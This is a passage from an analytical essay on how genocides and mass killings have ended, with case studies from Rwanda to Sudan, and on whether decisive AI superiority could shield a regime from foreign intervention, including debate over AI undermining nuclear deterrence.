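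Defeating the government and rescuing its victims required different strategies. The RPF advanced through weakly defended regions before closing in on the capital, which may have been its best route to victory but was not necessarily the quickest way to stop the genocide. RPF troops killed an estimated 25,000 to 45,000 people between April and August. Militias had been hunting down the remaining Tutsi since mid-May, so the RPF's victory probably saved many of the survivors. Most of the victims were already dead by then, as they were when the Allies defeated Germany.

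Foreign troops were also in Rwanda during the genocide. A UN force saved thousands of people but could not stop the killing. A French operation saved some Tutsi in the west, but it also shielded the perpetrators, who escaped into Zaire.

#### East Timor, Bosnia and Kosovo

In September 1999, after East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia, militias with ties to the Indonesian army killed civilians and burned towns across the territory. An Australian-led force landed later that month. In *Ending Mass Atrocities*, Smith and Jarvis (2018) conclude that the wave of violence was over before the troops arrived, although the intervention is often cited as a model of success. They combined existing atrocity data with eyewitness accounts and new interviews, and they credit Indonesian domestic politics and diplomatic pressure with forcing the country's leaders to bring the militias under control.

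The landing therefore did little to end the killing, but the threat of it may have mattered. Claire Smith stresses in her chapter of the World Peace Foundation volume that Australia threatened to intervene against Indonesia's wishes before it went in with Indonesia's permission. If the threat helped change Indonesian leaders' minds, foreign force contributed to the ending before any troops landed. Romania's leaders made a similar calculation in 1942 and 1943, when they kept Jews alive in case the Allies won. Researchers who classify endings by whether a foreign army defeated the killers will miss such effects and record these cases as the perpetrators' own change of policy.

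Bosnia is harder to classify. The Bosnian Serbs did most of their killing in 1992, while they were seizing more than 70 percent of the country, and the pace fell once they held that territory. In 1995 they massacred some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. NATO bombing then helped break the siege of Sarajevo, but a ground offensive by Croatian and Bosnian government forces, a quarrel between the Bosnian Serbs and their backers in Belgrade, and American diplomacy also helped end the war. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO's bombing was more clearly decisive, but the SSRC essay asks whether the start of the bombing accelerated the atrocities it was meant to prevent.

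#### Syria, 2024

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham captured Damascus on 8 December 2024, less than two weeks after they launched their offensive, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia. The United Nations had estimated that over 300,000 civilians died in the first ten years of the Syrian war. Assad's government and its allies probably killed most of them.

Syrians overthrew Assad, so this was a domestic defeat, but other countries greatly affected its timing. Russia and Iran had prolonged his rule by rescuing the government in the mid-2010s. By late 2024, Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. The absence of foreign support helped to end his rule. Turkey had also kept troops in the rebel-held part of the country and discouraged the government from retaking it.

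Whether Assad's fall ended a mass atrocity depends on the definition. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted fewer than 5,000 civilians killed by all sides each year from 2019 onwards. By the Tufts rule, the atrocity therefore ended in 2018, about six years before the regime fell, and it ended because Assad had largely won. Deaths in secret prisons might change this date, since many families never learned when their relatives died. The rebels' victory closed those prisons but did not end sectarian killing. In March 2025, fighters who included members of the new government's forces massacred Alawites, the minority to which Assad belongs. UN investigators reported about 1,400 deaths.

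### How the choice of cases changes the answer

With only 43 cases, reclassifying one changes the share ended by foreign force by more than two percentage points. The Tufts researchers list nine cases that other analysts might reasonably have coded differently.

| Choice of cases | Foreign endings | All cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Hazlett, as coded | 4 | 43 | 9% |
| The same, without Sierra Leone | 3 | 42 | 7% |
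| The same, with the RPF counted as foreign | 5 | 43 | 12% |
| SSRC essay | 3 | 19 | 16% |
| The same, with Kosovo | 4 | 19 | 21% |

Lowering the death threshold would add atrocities that outsiders stopped early, but also much smaller-scale killing by governments that nobody considered invading. Butcher and colleagues count an episode once an armed group has deliberately killed 25 members of a political, ethnic or religious group in a year, and they find 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017. Foreign force would have had to end about 19 of them to match Conley and Hazlett's 9 percent, which seems unlikely even with East Timor and Kosovo included.

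The starting date matters more, because a count that begins in 1945 excludes the two largest foreign defeats of killing regimes in modern history, those of Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. It also excludes the Armenian genocide and Stalin's famine in Ukraine, which ended in other ways. An earlier start would therefore not necessarily add much to the share of cases that foreign force ended, but it would raise those cases' share of deaths.

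For the period since 1945, weighting cases by deaths makes less difference than one might expect. The four atrocities that foreign force ended killed about two million people, assuming 1.1 million violent deaths in Cambodia, 500,000 in Bangladesh, 300,000 in Uganda and 50,000 in Sierra Leone. These four make up about 9 percent of cases, and their share of deaths would be higher than that only if the other 39 atrocities killed fewer than about 19 million people. That is plausible if one excludes the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed perhaps 30 million people. If one includes the famine, the share of deaths falls well below the share of cases.

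The weighting has a clearer effect over a longer period. Anderton and Brauer (2019) conservatively count about 100 million deaths from mass atrocities since 1900. The Holocaust and the deaths of Soviet prisoners account for 9.3 million of these, and Cambodia, Bangladesh and Uganda for another 2.7 million, counting deaths from hunger and disease in Cambodia. Together these are about 12 percent of the total. Adding the political scientist R. J. Rummel's estimate of roughly six million people killed by Japan would raise the share to 18 percent. These percentages are rough because the sources define atrocities differently.

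Weighting cases by deaths is an odd way to judge intervention, because an army that arrives early saves more people but gets less weight for ending a smaller atrocity. The number of people each invasion saved would be a better measure, but there are only guesses at it, like those for Cambodia.

These figures limit how much it could matter, on average, if foreign armies could no longer defeat genocidal regimes. Perpetrators responsible for roughly four-fifths of the deaths since 1900 stopped for other reasons, often because they had finished the killing they intended. But the minority whom foreign armies stopped included the Nazis, who had plans to kill tens of millions more people.

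### Whether intervention reduces the killing

An intervention can save lives without ending an atrocity. In SIPRI's *Humanitarian Military Intervention* (2007), the political scientist Taylor Seybolt estimates how many lives 17 military operations of the 1990s saved, in places including Iraq, Somalia, Bosnia, Rwanda, Kosovo and East Timor. He finds both successes and failures, sometimes within the same conflict.

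Matthew Krain's *International Intervention and the Severity of Genocides and Politicides* (2005) tested whether the yearly scale of killing fell after different kinds of military intervention in episodes under way between 1955 and 1997. Killing tended to fall when the interveners opposed the perpetrators or aided their victims, while impartial interventions seemed to have no effect. Krain also found no sign that challenging the perpetrators made matters worse for their victims.

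Jacob Kathman and Reed Wood reached a different conclusion in *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill* (2011), which distinguished the short-term effects of intervention from the long-term ones. They reasoned that a government resorts to mass killing when it feels threatened and when killing has few drawbacks compared with the alternatives. A hostile army adds to the drawbacks but also makes the government feel more threatened, so the killing may increase before it declines. An impartial force can add to the drawbacks while reducing the threat. They found that impartial interventions did the most to reduce killing in the long run.

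Neither result is very secure. Few states have ever sent troops into an ongoing genocide, and they did not choose their cases at random. If they prefer to intervene where the killers are weak, intervention will look more effective than it is, and if they wait until the killing is at its worst, it may decline afterwards anyway. Conley and Hazlett do not list neutral peacekeepers among the decisive causes, but this is compatible with Kathman and Wood's finding, because a force that gradually reduces killing may contribute to a strategic shift without being its main cause. In Darfur, for example, de Waal credits a ceasefire and a small group of African Union monitors with helping to reduce the violence, which did not fall further when a much larger UN force came later.

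#### Kuperman's moral hazard argument

The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the prospect of rescue can cause the atrocities that rescuers hope to stop. He borrows the term "moral hazard" from economics, where it describes the way insurance can encourage people to take risks. A weak minority that expects foreign help has less reason to avoid a rebellion it would lose on its own. The state then takes revenge on the minority's civilians, and the foreign help arrives late or not at all. Kuperman's main evidence comes from the Balkans. In a 2008 article, he drew on interviews with Bosnian Muslim and Kosovo Albanian leaders, some of whom had expected the state to retaliate against their people and had counted on the West to intervene.

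Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in 2012 that Kuperman's theory explains few rebellions, since most groups take up arms for other reasons. They also saw no increase in rebellion or mass atrocity as governments came to accept a "responsibility to protect" civilians abroad. The rarity of foreign endings, four in 43 cases, gives rebel leaders little reason to count on rescue, but it is weak evidence against the theory, which requires only that some leaders expect help, as came in Kosovo.

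Kuperman's argument applies to far fewer cases than his critics sometimes fear, because it requires victims whose leaders chose to rebel in the hope of rescue. That was not true of the Jews of Europe or of most of the Cambodians who died under Pol Pot. In East Pakistan, the army attacked a movement that had just won an election. India, Vietnam and Tanzania also invaded largely for their own reasons, so their victories gave other minorities little cause to expect rescue.

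Moral hazard is a more serious objection to helping rebels than to invading. Bellamy warns that arming rebels can produce a long civil war with continuing atrocities, which he calls "the worst of all outcomes". He adds that a settlement protecting the perpetrators' main interests may save more people. The Bosnian war ended with a similar settlement, which left the Bosnian Serbs in control of much of the land they had ethnically cleansed, and the mass killing stopped.

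## Why some killing regimes were invaded and others were not

Adolf Hitler, Pol Pot and Idi Amin all attacked countries whose armies later overthrew them. Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong were responsible for more deaths than Pol Pot and Amin, and both died in office. The number of victims seems to have had little effect on which regimes foreign armies overthrew. It mattered much more whether a strong enough country had its own reasons to fight, and the regimes that fell had usually provoked the countries that defeated them.

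### What an invasion required

A genocidal regime fell to a foreign military only when an outside power was able to win, had its own motive for fighting and would accept the losses of a war, and when no protector of the regime could stop that power.

| Condition | Nazi Germany | Khmer Rouge | Amin's Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power able to win | Only a coalition including the Soviet Union and the United States | Vietnam alone | Tanzania, with Ugandan exiles |
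| Motive | Survival, and preventing German control of Europe | Ending border raids and replacing an ally of China | Recovering territory and removing a hostile neighbour |
| Cost to the victors | Tens of millions of dead | A Chinese attack, diplomatic isolation and a ten-year occupation | Heavy spending by a poor country |
| Protector | None strong enough | China, which attacked Vietnam too late | Libya, whose troops lost |

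None of the victors went to war mainly to rescue civilians. Britain and France declared war on Germany over its invasion of Poland, and Germany later attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. Tanzania comes closest to an exception, since Nyerere had denounced Amin's killings for years, but the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, quoted by Heller, judged that humanitarian motives there "were far from paramount". Scholars generally think India intervened in East Pakistan in 1971 mainly to stop the flow of refugees, although it told the UN Security Council that it had "absolutely nothing but the purest of motives".

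Heller also cites Andreas Krieg's study of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003. Krieg judged only three of them, in northern Iraq, Somalia and East Timor, to be primarily humanitarian. The intervening troops did not have to conquer a hostile capital in any of the three.

A country's motive for fighting affects how much it will sacrifice. Kenworthy (2025), in *US military intervention abroad*, lists 405,000 American dead in the Second World War, which cost 36 percent of national output in its peak year, and 32 in Bosnia and Kosovo combined. NATO limited itself to high-altitude bombing in Kosovo to protect its own forces, but this did little to protect civilians on the ground.

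Killers can exploit this reluctance. According to SSRC, the organisers of the Rwandan genocide spent the three years before April 1994 testing ways to kill people and keep foreigners from interfering, and one of their methods was to kill peacekeepers so that the UN force would leave. They murdered ten Belgian soldiers at the start of the genocide, and Belgium withdrew its contingent.

Foreign states must also be able and willing to invade at the same time. Brands argues that the European democracies could have crushed Hitler while he was weak but were unwilling to, and that by the time they were willing, they needed Stalin's help. Victory then left Soviet troops occupying half of Europe.

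### Whether killing regimes start wars they lose

Some evidence suggests that brutal governments are unusually aggressive abroad. *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) scored states on ethnic discrimination, discrimination against women, and abuses of personal security. The worst-scoring states were more likely to become involved in military disputes, especially violent ones. *Rogue states and territorial disputes* (Mitchell and Trumbore) found that a record of such abuses raised the chance of a territorial claim by as much as 500 percent. Hitler, Pol Pot and Amin all fought over territory.

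The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared dictators who answer to a circle of officials or officers with those who answer to nobody (discussed in Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*). The unconstrained dictators started more military disputes and were more likely to lose their wars. They were also more likely to stay in power after losing, which is one reason few regimes fall to foreign defeat even though battlefield defeats are not rare.

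Repression can also ruin an army. In the same roundtable, Alexander Downes describes research on "coup-proofing", in which rulers who fear their own officers replace competent men with loyal ones, divide their forces and restrict training. Amin killed many of his experienced officers, and the Khmer Rouge massacred their own people in the zone that Vietnam was about to invade. Stalin did something similar on a larger scale, and in 1937 and 1938 the authorities arrested more than half of the Soviet Union's high-ranking officers (Harris School of Public Policy, 2025). In the winter of 1939–40, the Soviet army lost over 100,000 men fighting Finland, a country of fewer than four million people.

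These studies are only indirect evidence about genocidal regimes, because most repressive governments never commit mass killing and a "military dispute" may be only a threat. A regime that murders civilians while losing a civil war may also behave differently from one that is secure at home.

In *Repression and International Conflict*, Hummel (2014) analyzed data from 1976 to 2004 and found that states that tortured, killed and imprisoned more of their people were more likely to start a conflict the following year. But the most extreme repressors were almost never the target of one. Hummel suggests that a government's violence at home deters other states by showing that it is ready to use force.

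A "target" here is the state that faces the first military move, so Cambodia counts as having started the fighting with Vietnam in 1977, and Uganda the fighting with Tanzania in 1978. The invasions that destroyed Pol Pot and Amin are therefore compatible with Hummel's finding. They fit the explanation less well, since the Khmer Rouge's brutality did not deter Vietnam. A simpler explanation is that other states rarely have much to gain from attacking a murderous government that leaves them alone.

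#### The cases we do not see

Killing regimes do seem to start more wars than other states, but the cases that ended in foreign defeat make the connection look stronger than it is. Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda, the three governments among Conley and Hazlett's foreign endings, all attacked the countries that defeated them, although India had been supporting Bengali guerrillas for months before Pakistan's air raid of December 1971. These cases show how such invasions come about, but to know how often an aggressive killing regime falls, we would also have to count the ones that attacked their neighbours and survived.

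Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and fought it to a stalemate. He invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost to an American-led coalition, which suffered few casualties but stopped well short of Baghdad. His forces then killed tens of thousands of people while suppressing uprisings in the north and south, and he stayed in power for another twelve years.

Regimes that were just as murderous but more careful abroad gave stronger countries no reason to invade, and none was defeated by a foreign army. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed 500,000 to 600,000 communists and suspected sympathisers in 1965 and 1966, by Lee and Ducci's figures. In 1966 Suharto also ended the armed confrontation with Malaysia that his predecessor had begun. In Burundi in 1972, a Tutsi-dominated government spent three months killing much of the educated Hutu class and then stopped, apparently because it thought it had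 achieved its aim.

This limits what we can learn from the foreign defeats about the value of invasion being possible. The victims in Indonesia and Burundi had almost no prospect of rescue by a foreign army, so they would have lost very little if it had been impossible. Making invasion impossible would mainly harm people living under regimes reckless enough to provoke a stronger state. That harm could still be enormous, because Nazi Germany was such a regime.

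Selection can also hide some of the benefits of foreign force. When fear of invasion deters a government from mass killing, there is no atrocity for researchers to count. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, though Romania's decision to keep its remaining Jews alive suggests that fear of a foreign victory can restrain a government.

### Stalin, Mao and the Kims

Stalin's Soviet Union and North Korea both faced invasions, but neither regime fell. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and came close to Moscow. A German victory would have ended Stalin's killing but replaced him with a worse killer. American-led forces captured North Korea's capital in 1950 but then had to retreat. Mao's China never faced an invasion on that scale.

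#### The Soviet Union

Stalin's rule included the famine of 1932–33, the mass deportation of ethnic minorities and the Great Terror. *Outline of the Great Purge (Soviet Union)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates the main phase of the Terror from August 1936 to 17 November 1938. It gives an official total of 681,692 executions, plus 116,000 deaths in the camps, and estimates of 700,000 to 1.2 million deaths overall.

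The Terror ended when Stalin and his premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, signed a decree on 17 November 1938 halting the mass operations. Official figures for political executions fell from 328,618 in 1938 to 2,552 in 1939. No army had threatened Moscow, and nobody inside the country had forced Stalin to stop. But in the spring of 1940 the same police force shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners on the leadership's instructions.

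Killing on this scale ended for good only when Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. They had selfish reasons to make the country less dangerous, since several had had good reason to fear that Stalin would purge them next. But they kept the one-party state, the secret police and political imprisonment, and the Soviet Union lasted another 38 years.

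#### China

The worst catastrophe under Mao was the famine that accompanied the Great Leap Forward, his attempt to industrialise China through collective farms and backyard steelmaking. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao’s Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* puts the deaths between 1958 and 1962 at 36 million, including 10.3 million in Sichuan province. The Council on Foreign Relations gives 45 million, which includes violent deaths.

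Whether the famine counts as a mass atrocity is debatable, because Mao was trying to increase grain and steel production, not to kill people. But the government caused it and kept it going. Local officials competed to report exaggerated harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on those reports. Many officials knew people were starving but did not dare to contradict Mao. The leadership began to reverse its policies only in 1961. The outside world knew almost nothing about the famine, so it could hardly have motivated anyone to intervene.

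The change of policy saved a great many lives but also contributed to the next disaster. The Chinese case study published alongside Tufts University's *Colombia* describes how Mao appeared to lose his dominance within the party when other leaders hinted that his policies had caused the famine. Many researchers suspect that he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 partly to regain that dominance.

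Students and workers formed rebel groups, attacked officials and people from supposedly reactionary families, and then fought each other. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder, 2014) uses data from the published histories of 2,213 cities and counties. Rebels had seized power in more than three-quarters of these places by the end of March 1967. Walder estimates that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died by the end of 1971 and that at least 22 million suffered some form of persecution.

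Most of the reported events involved rebels, but the authorities caused the vast majority of the casualties, many of them while restoring order. Campaigns against suspected enemies peaked in 1968 and again in early 1970, after most of the fighting between rebel groups was over. Mao's decision to rein in the rebels therefore led to more killing for a time. The Tufts account differs slightly, placing about 600,000 of some 1.5 million deaths before 1968, although soldiers caused some of those too.

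The violence subsided during the early 1970s, and the Cultural Revolution formally ended with Mao's death in September 1976. His successors abandoned mass campaigns of this kind. Repression has continued, but it has killed far fewer people. The army killed hundreds of protesters, and possibly many more, in Beijing in 1989. From 2017 the government detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

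#### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of a protector preventing a foreign defeat. Its founder, Kim Il-sung, invaded the South in June 1950, and by October an American-led army had taken Pyongyang. The United States and its allies had the strength and a motive to overthrow him, and they were willing to fight. China then sent hundreds of thousands of troops and drove the American-led army back. By Kenworthy's figures, 37,000 Americans died in the war.

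The government that China rescued later built a system of political prison camps. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2014 that the camps still held between 80,000 and 120,000 people, and that hundreds of thousands had died in them over five decades. A toll of 200,000 would average 4,000 deaths a year, below the Tufts threshold of 5,000, so a dataset using that threshold might omit the camps. Famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands more.

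North Korea's camps outlasted both Kim Il-sung, who died in 1994, and his son Kim Jong-il, who died in 2011. What followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao was very different, and hereditary succession may be part of the reason. Stalin's colleagues could blame the worst crimes on him after he died and feel safer for it, but each later Kim inherited his right to rule from the man whose policies he would have had to repudiate.

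### What nuclear weapons explain

It is tempting to assume that nuclear weapons protected all three of these regimes. The dates show that they cannot explain much of it.

| State | First nuclear test | Mass deaths before the test | Mass deaths after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Famine, Great Terror, wartime deportations | None on that scale |
| China | October 1964 | Killings during land reform, Great Leap famine | Cultural Revolution |
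| North Korea | October 2006 | 1990s famine, most of the known camp deaths | Continuing deaths in the camps |

In China, about 95 percent of the deaths from the Great Leap famine and the Cultural Revolution came from the famine, which ended two years before the country had nuclear weapons.

Size explains more about which regimes were invaded. Germany launched a surprise invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 with over three million men, after Stalin had badly weakened his own officer corps, and still lost. No other country was in a position to do better. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 but did not try to overthrow Stalin, whose army was by then in central Europe. China had some 650 million people, an alliance with the Soviet Union from 1950, and an army that had just fought the Americans to a stalemate in Korea.

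North Korea is small, so its protection from invasion depended more on its allies and on the damage it could do to South Korea. In 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the United States considered bombing the country's main nuclear site. It was cautious partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, South Korea's capital, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

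Nuclear weapons can protect a regime that has lost its other protections. China had already lost its Soviet ally when it first tested a bomb. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on the border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, and China's small arsenal was probably one of several reasons. The episode also shows that having only a few bombs may tempt an enemy to strike early.

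Pakistan is a better example of how nuclear weapons deter invasion. India defeated its army in the east in December 1971. Pakistan's leaders decided the following month to develop nuclear weapons, and the country first tested them in 1998. India is still much stronger, but it could not repeat the 1971 campaign without risking nuclear war. Iraq and Libya never completed a bomb, and foreign forces helped to overthrow both governments. North Korean state media have cited both cases as reasons for keeping the country's nuclear weapons.

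Nuclear weapons add most to the safety of a regime that a stronger neighbour could otherwise defeat. Amin's Uganda and the Khmer Rouge's Cambodia were both vulnerable in this way.

### Protection by other states

During the Cold War, some killing regimes had the support of the country best able to stop them. Lee and Ducci describe how the United States gave the Indonesian army a list of 5,000 communist officials and ticked off the names of those killed. American aid to the army increased as evidence of the massacres grew. In 1975, President Gerald Ford and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger approved Indonesia's plan to invade East Timor, asking mainly that the invasion succeed quickly.

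Nobody was planning to invade Indonesia, so the United States did not shield it from attack. Lee and Ducci looked at six Asian atrocities and found no evidence that American presidents had ever debated intervening in any of them. American patronage mattered chiefly because it removed the most capable potential intervener, but it also kept the killers supplied.

Patrons often failed to stop countries that did want to invade. In 1971, President Richard Nixon's administration sent arms to Pakistan through Jordan, Iran and Turkey, despite an American embargo. It also shared intelligence with China, hoping Chinese troops would move towards India's border, and sent warships to the Bay of Bengal. India, which had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union that August, kept fighting and won in under two weeks. Of these patrons, only China, in Korea, fought on a scale that could save its client.

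The end of the Cold War removed some but not all of these protections. Kenworthy writes that Chinese objections kept the UN from authorising troops for Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2004. In 2017, when Myanmar's army was killing Rohingya Muslims and driving them out of the country, China and Russia refused to support a Security Council resolution until Britain and France weakened it to a statement. Western governments also had their own reasons to hold back over Darfur. They were trying to protect a peace process between Sudan's north and south, and SSRC thinks this did much to reduce their interest in Darfur when the violence was at its worst.

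#### Sudan's present war

In April 2023, war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the militias responsible for much of the killing in Darfur twenty years earlier. UN experts cited an estimate that 10,000 to 15,000 people died that year in the Darfur city of El Geneina, where the RSF and allied militias hunted down members of the Masalit people. The United States declared in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide. That October, after a siege of about eighteen months, the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, and massacred civilians there.

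The same experts said there were credible reports that the United Arab Emirates was sending weapons to the RSF through Chad. The Emirates denies this. The army, which has also killed many civilians, has had support from Egypt and has obtained drones from Iran and Turkey.

The RSF has no nuclear weapons and no ally pledged to fight for it. A major power could surely defeat it in the field, though occupying Darfur afterwards would be much harder. But foreign governments lack a motive to invade. Those with the strongest interests in Sudan have pursued them by backing one side or the other, which demands far less of them than sending an army. More distant governments have not considered the war important enough to fight in.

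Foreign weapons for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) make it harder for other Sudanese forces to end the killing themselves, much as Russian and Iranian help kept Assad in power in Syria. Cutting off the RSF's suppliers is far more realistic than an invasion, though it would not guarantee the RSF's defeat.

### How killing ends without a threat of invasion

Stalin's and Mao's campaigns ended without foreign armies, most of them fairly quickly. The Great Terror lasted a little over two years and the Great Leap famine about four. But both men stayed in power and started new campaigns. Mass killing or avoidable mass death recurred in each country for more than twenty years, from the Soviet famine of 1932 to Stalin's death and from the Communist victory of 1949 to Mao's. If the danger of invasion had been the main restraint on such rulers, one might expect their campaigns to have lasted much longer.

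That danger may have made some of the killing worse. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a major war and launched the Terror partly to eliminate people who might side with an invader. The Khmer Rouge used similar reasoning when they massacred the easterners. A regime that felt completely safe from foreign attack would have one less reason to look for traitors, although dictators have usually found other reasons.

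The deaths of rulers mattered more than anything foreigners did, but they did not reliably end atrocities. The worst killing ended with the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but North Korea's prison camps remained after both Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il died. Four deaths are far too few to estimate how often a change of ruler ends an atrocity.

It would also be risky to apply the Soviet and Chinese experience to a regime like Hitler's, which aimed to leave no survivors. SSRC considers attempts at complete extermination rare and gives three examples: the Holocaust, Rwanda and the German campaign against the Herero in Namibia. Armed enemies stopped the first two. No outside power threatened to intervene in the third, which continued until its commanders thought they had finished.

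## Whether decisive AI superiority would rule out outside intervention

The third premise, that no outside power could defeat a regime with decisive AI superiority, is true by definition. It is much less certain that any state could get that far ahead. It is also unclear how much worse off such a regime's victims would be than people living under a nuclear-armed regime, which foreign armies already leave alone.

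### Three kinds of superiority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher threshold in 2014. Under his definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other things would let it achieve "complete world domination". A regime can block intervention with far less, because it can be safe from invasion without being able to make other states obey it, let alone rule them.

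| What the regime has | What outsiders could still do | What happens to people who flee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety from invasion | Shelter refugees, arm rebels, impose sanctions | They are safe in any country willing to take them |
| Power to coerce other states | Help only where the regime does not much mind | Host governments may expel them or hand them over |
| Control of the whole world | Nothing | They have nowhere to go |

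In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace complains that Bostrom's phrase lumps together many different things. He points out that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

### What AI would add to nuclear weapons

A regime with a secure nuclear arsenal has little to fear from foreign armies, whatever it does at home. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and can still do little to make it change course on anything it cares about. AI would add little to that protection, but it could greatly expand what such a regime could do abroad.

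Refuge in another country saved many of the Jews who fled into the Soviet interior and many of the Ugandans who left West Nile, and it gave the Rwandan rebels somewhere to build an army. A regime that could coerce its neighbours might have closed these refuges without a war. If the Swiss government had had no hope of resisting, Germany could have demanded that Switzerland hand over its Jews. An ally of a regime that could not lose would also have no reason to hedge against defeat, as Romania did.

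The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think AI could have large effects abroad even if every nuclear arsenal survives. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) considers a country that alone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Nuclear states rarely threaten each other with nuclear weapons over wars in third countries, so the side with the better conventional forces usually wins those wars. A country with AGI could therefore start and win many of them. It could also protect a client government that was killing its own people, as China protected North Korea in 1950.

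Amin's Uganda and Pol Pot's Cambodia were poor, and the Khmer Rouge had emptied Cambodia's schools and cities. Countries like these would be very unlikely to lead the world in AI, so their regimes could become immune to invasion only with a protector. Nazi Germany, an advanced industrial power, is the only one of the three that resembles a state that might gain decisive AI superiority itself.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

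A state with decisive AI superiority would have to be able to overcome its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, says an attacker could do this by destroying all of the other side's weapons before launch, cutting the links between its leaders and those weapons, or shooting down whatever it fires back.

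Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with each of these, but probably not enough. Pimpale (2026) is more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that enormous expense, rather than any law of physics, has prevented a disarming strike, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country leading in AI.

#### Submarines and mobile launchers

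Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and Pimpale proposes watching for them from space. Under some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect, and satellites with lasers could spot even a stationary one at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method can follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need fleets of underwater drones to trail each one.

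Winter-Levy doubts that this would work across a whole ocean. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A navy can also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its boats close to home behind its own sensors. The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but never good enough to attempt a disarming strike. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing just one could be catastrophic. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

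AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. Governments already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can read, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide pictures for training a recognition system. If AI narrowed the search enough, the attacker could destroy the whole remaining area with nuclear weapons without locating each truck exactly. But the defender has cheap ways to widen the search again, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks and driving the launchers faster.

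The attacker would also have to hit every target at almost the same moment. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that an attacker unsure of a submarine's exact position would have to use many warheads to cover large areas of ocean. This would be especially hard for China because it has only about 600 warheads.

#### Command systems

The American system for detecting an attack and ordering a response has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy thinks AI could do the most damage to these systems by hacking them, though nobody outside them can judge how vulnerable they are. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war.

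Pimpale thinks AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay an early-warning system, though he doesn't expect anyone to take one over outright. Missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a short delay would help the attacker.

Silencing the leadership might not prevent retaliation anyway. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead, and Russia has reportedly kept it.

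#### Missile defence

Pimpale's argument about missile defence depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to counter each weapon the other side adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper than attack.

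But this would be a hundredfold fall in price, and he predicts only about a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic on his own figures. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs, including materials and physical labour, by around 70 to 80 percent.

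Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there too, because engineering and testing account for most of the cost of many components. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He is probably right about equipment that companies make in small numbers. But he is considering tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and an order that size would spread the engineering costs over many units even without AI.

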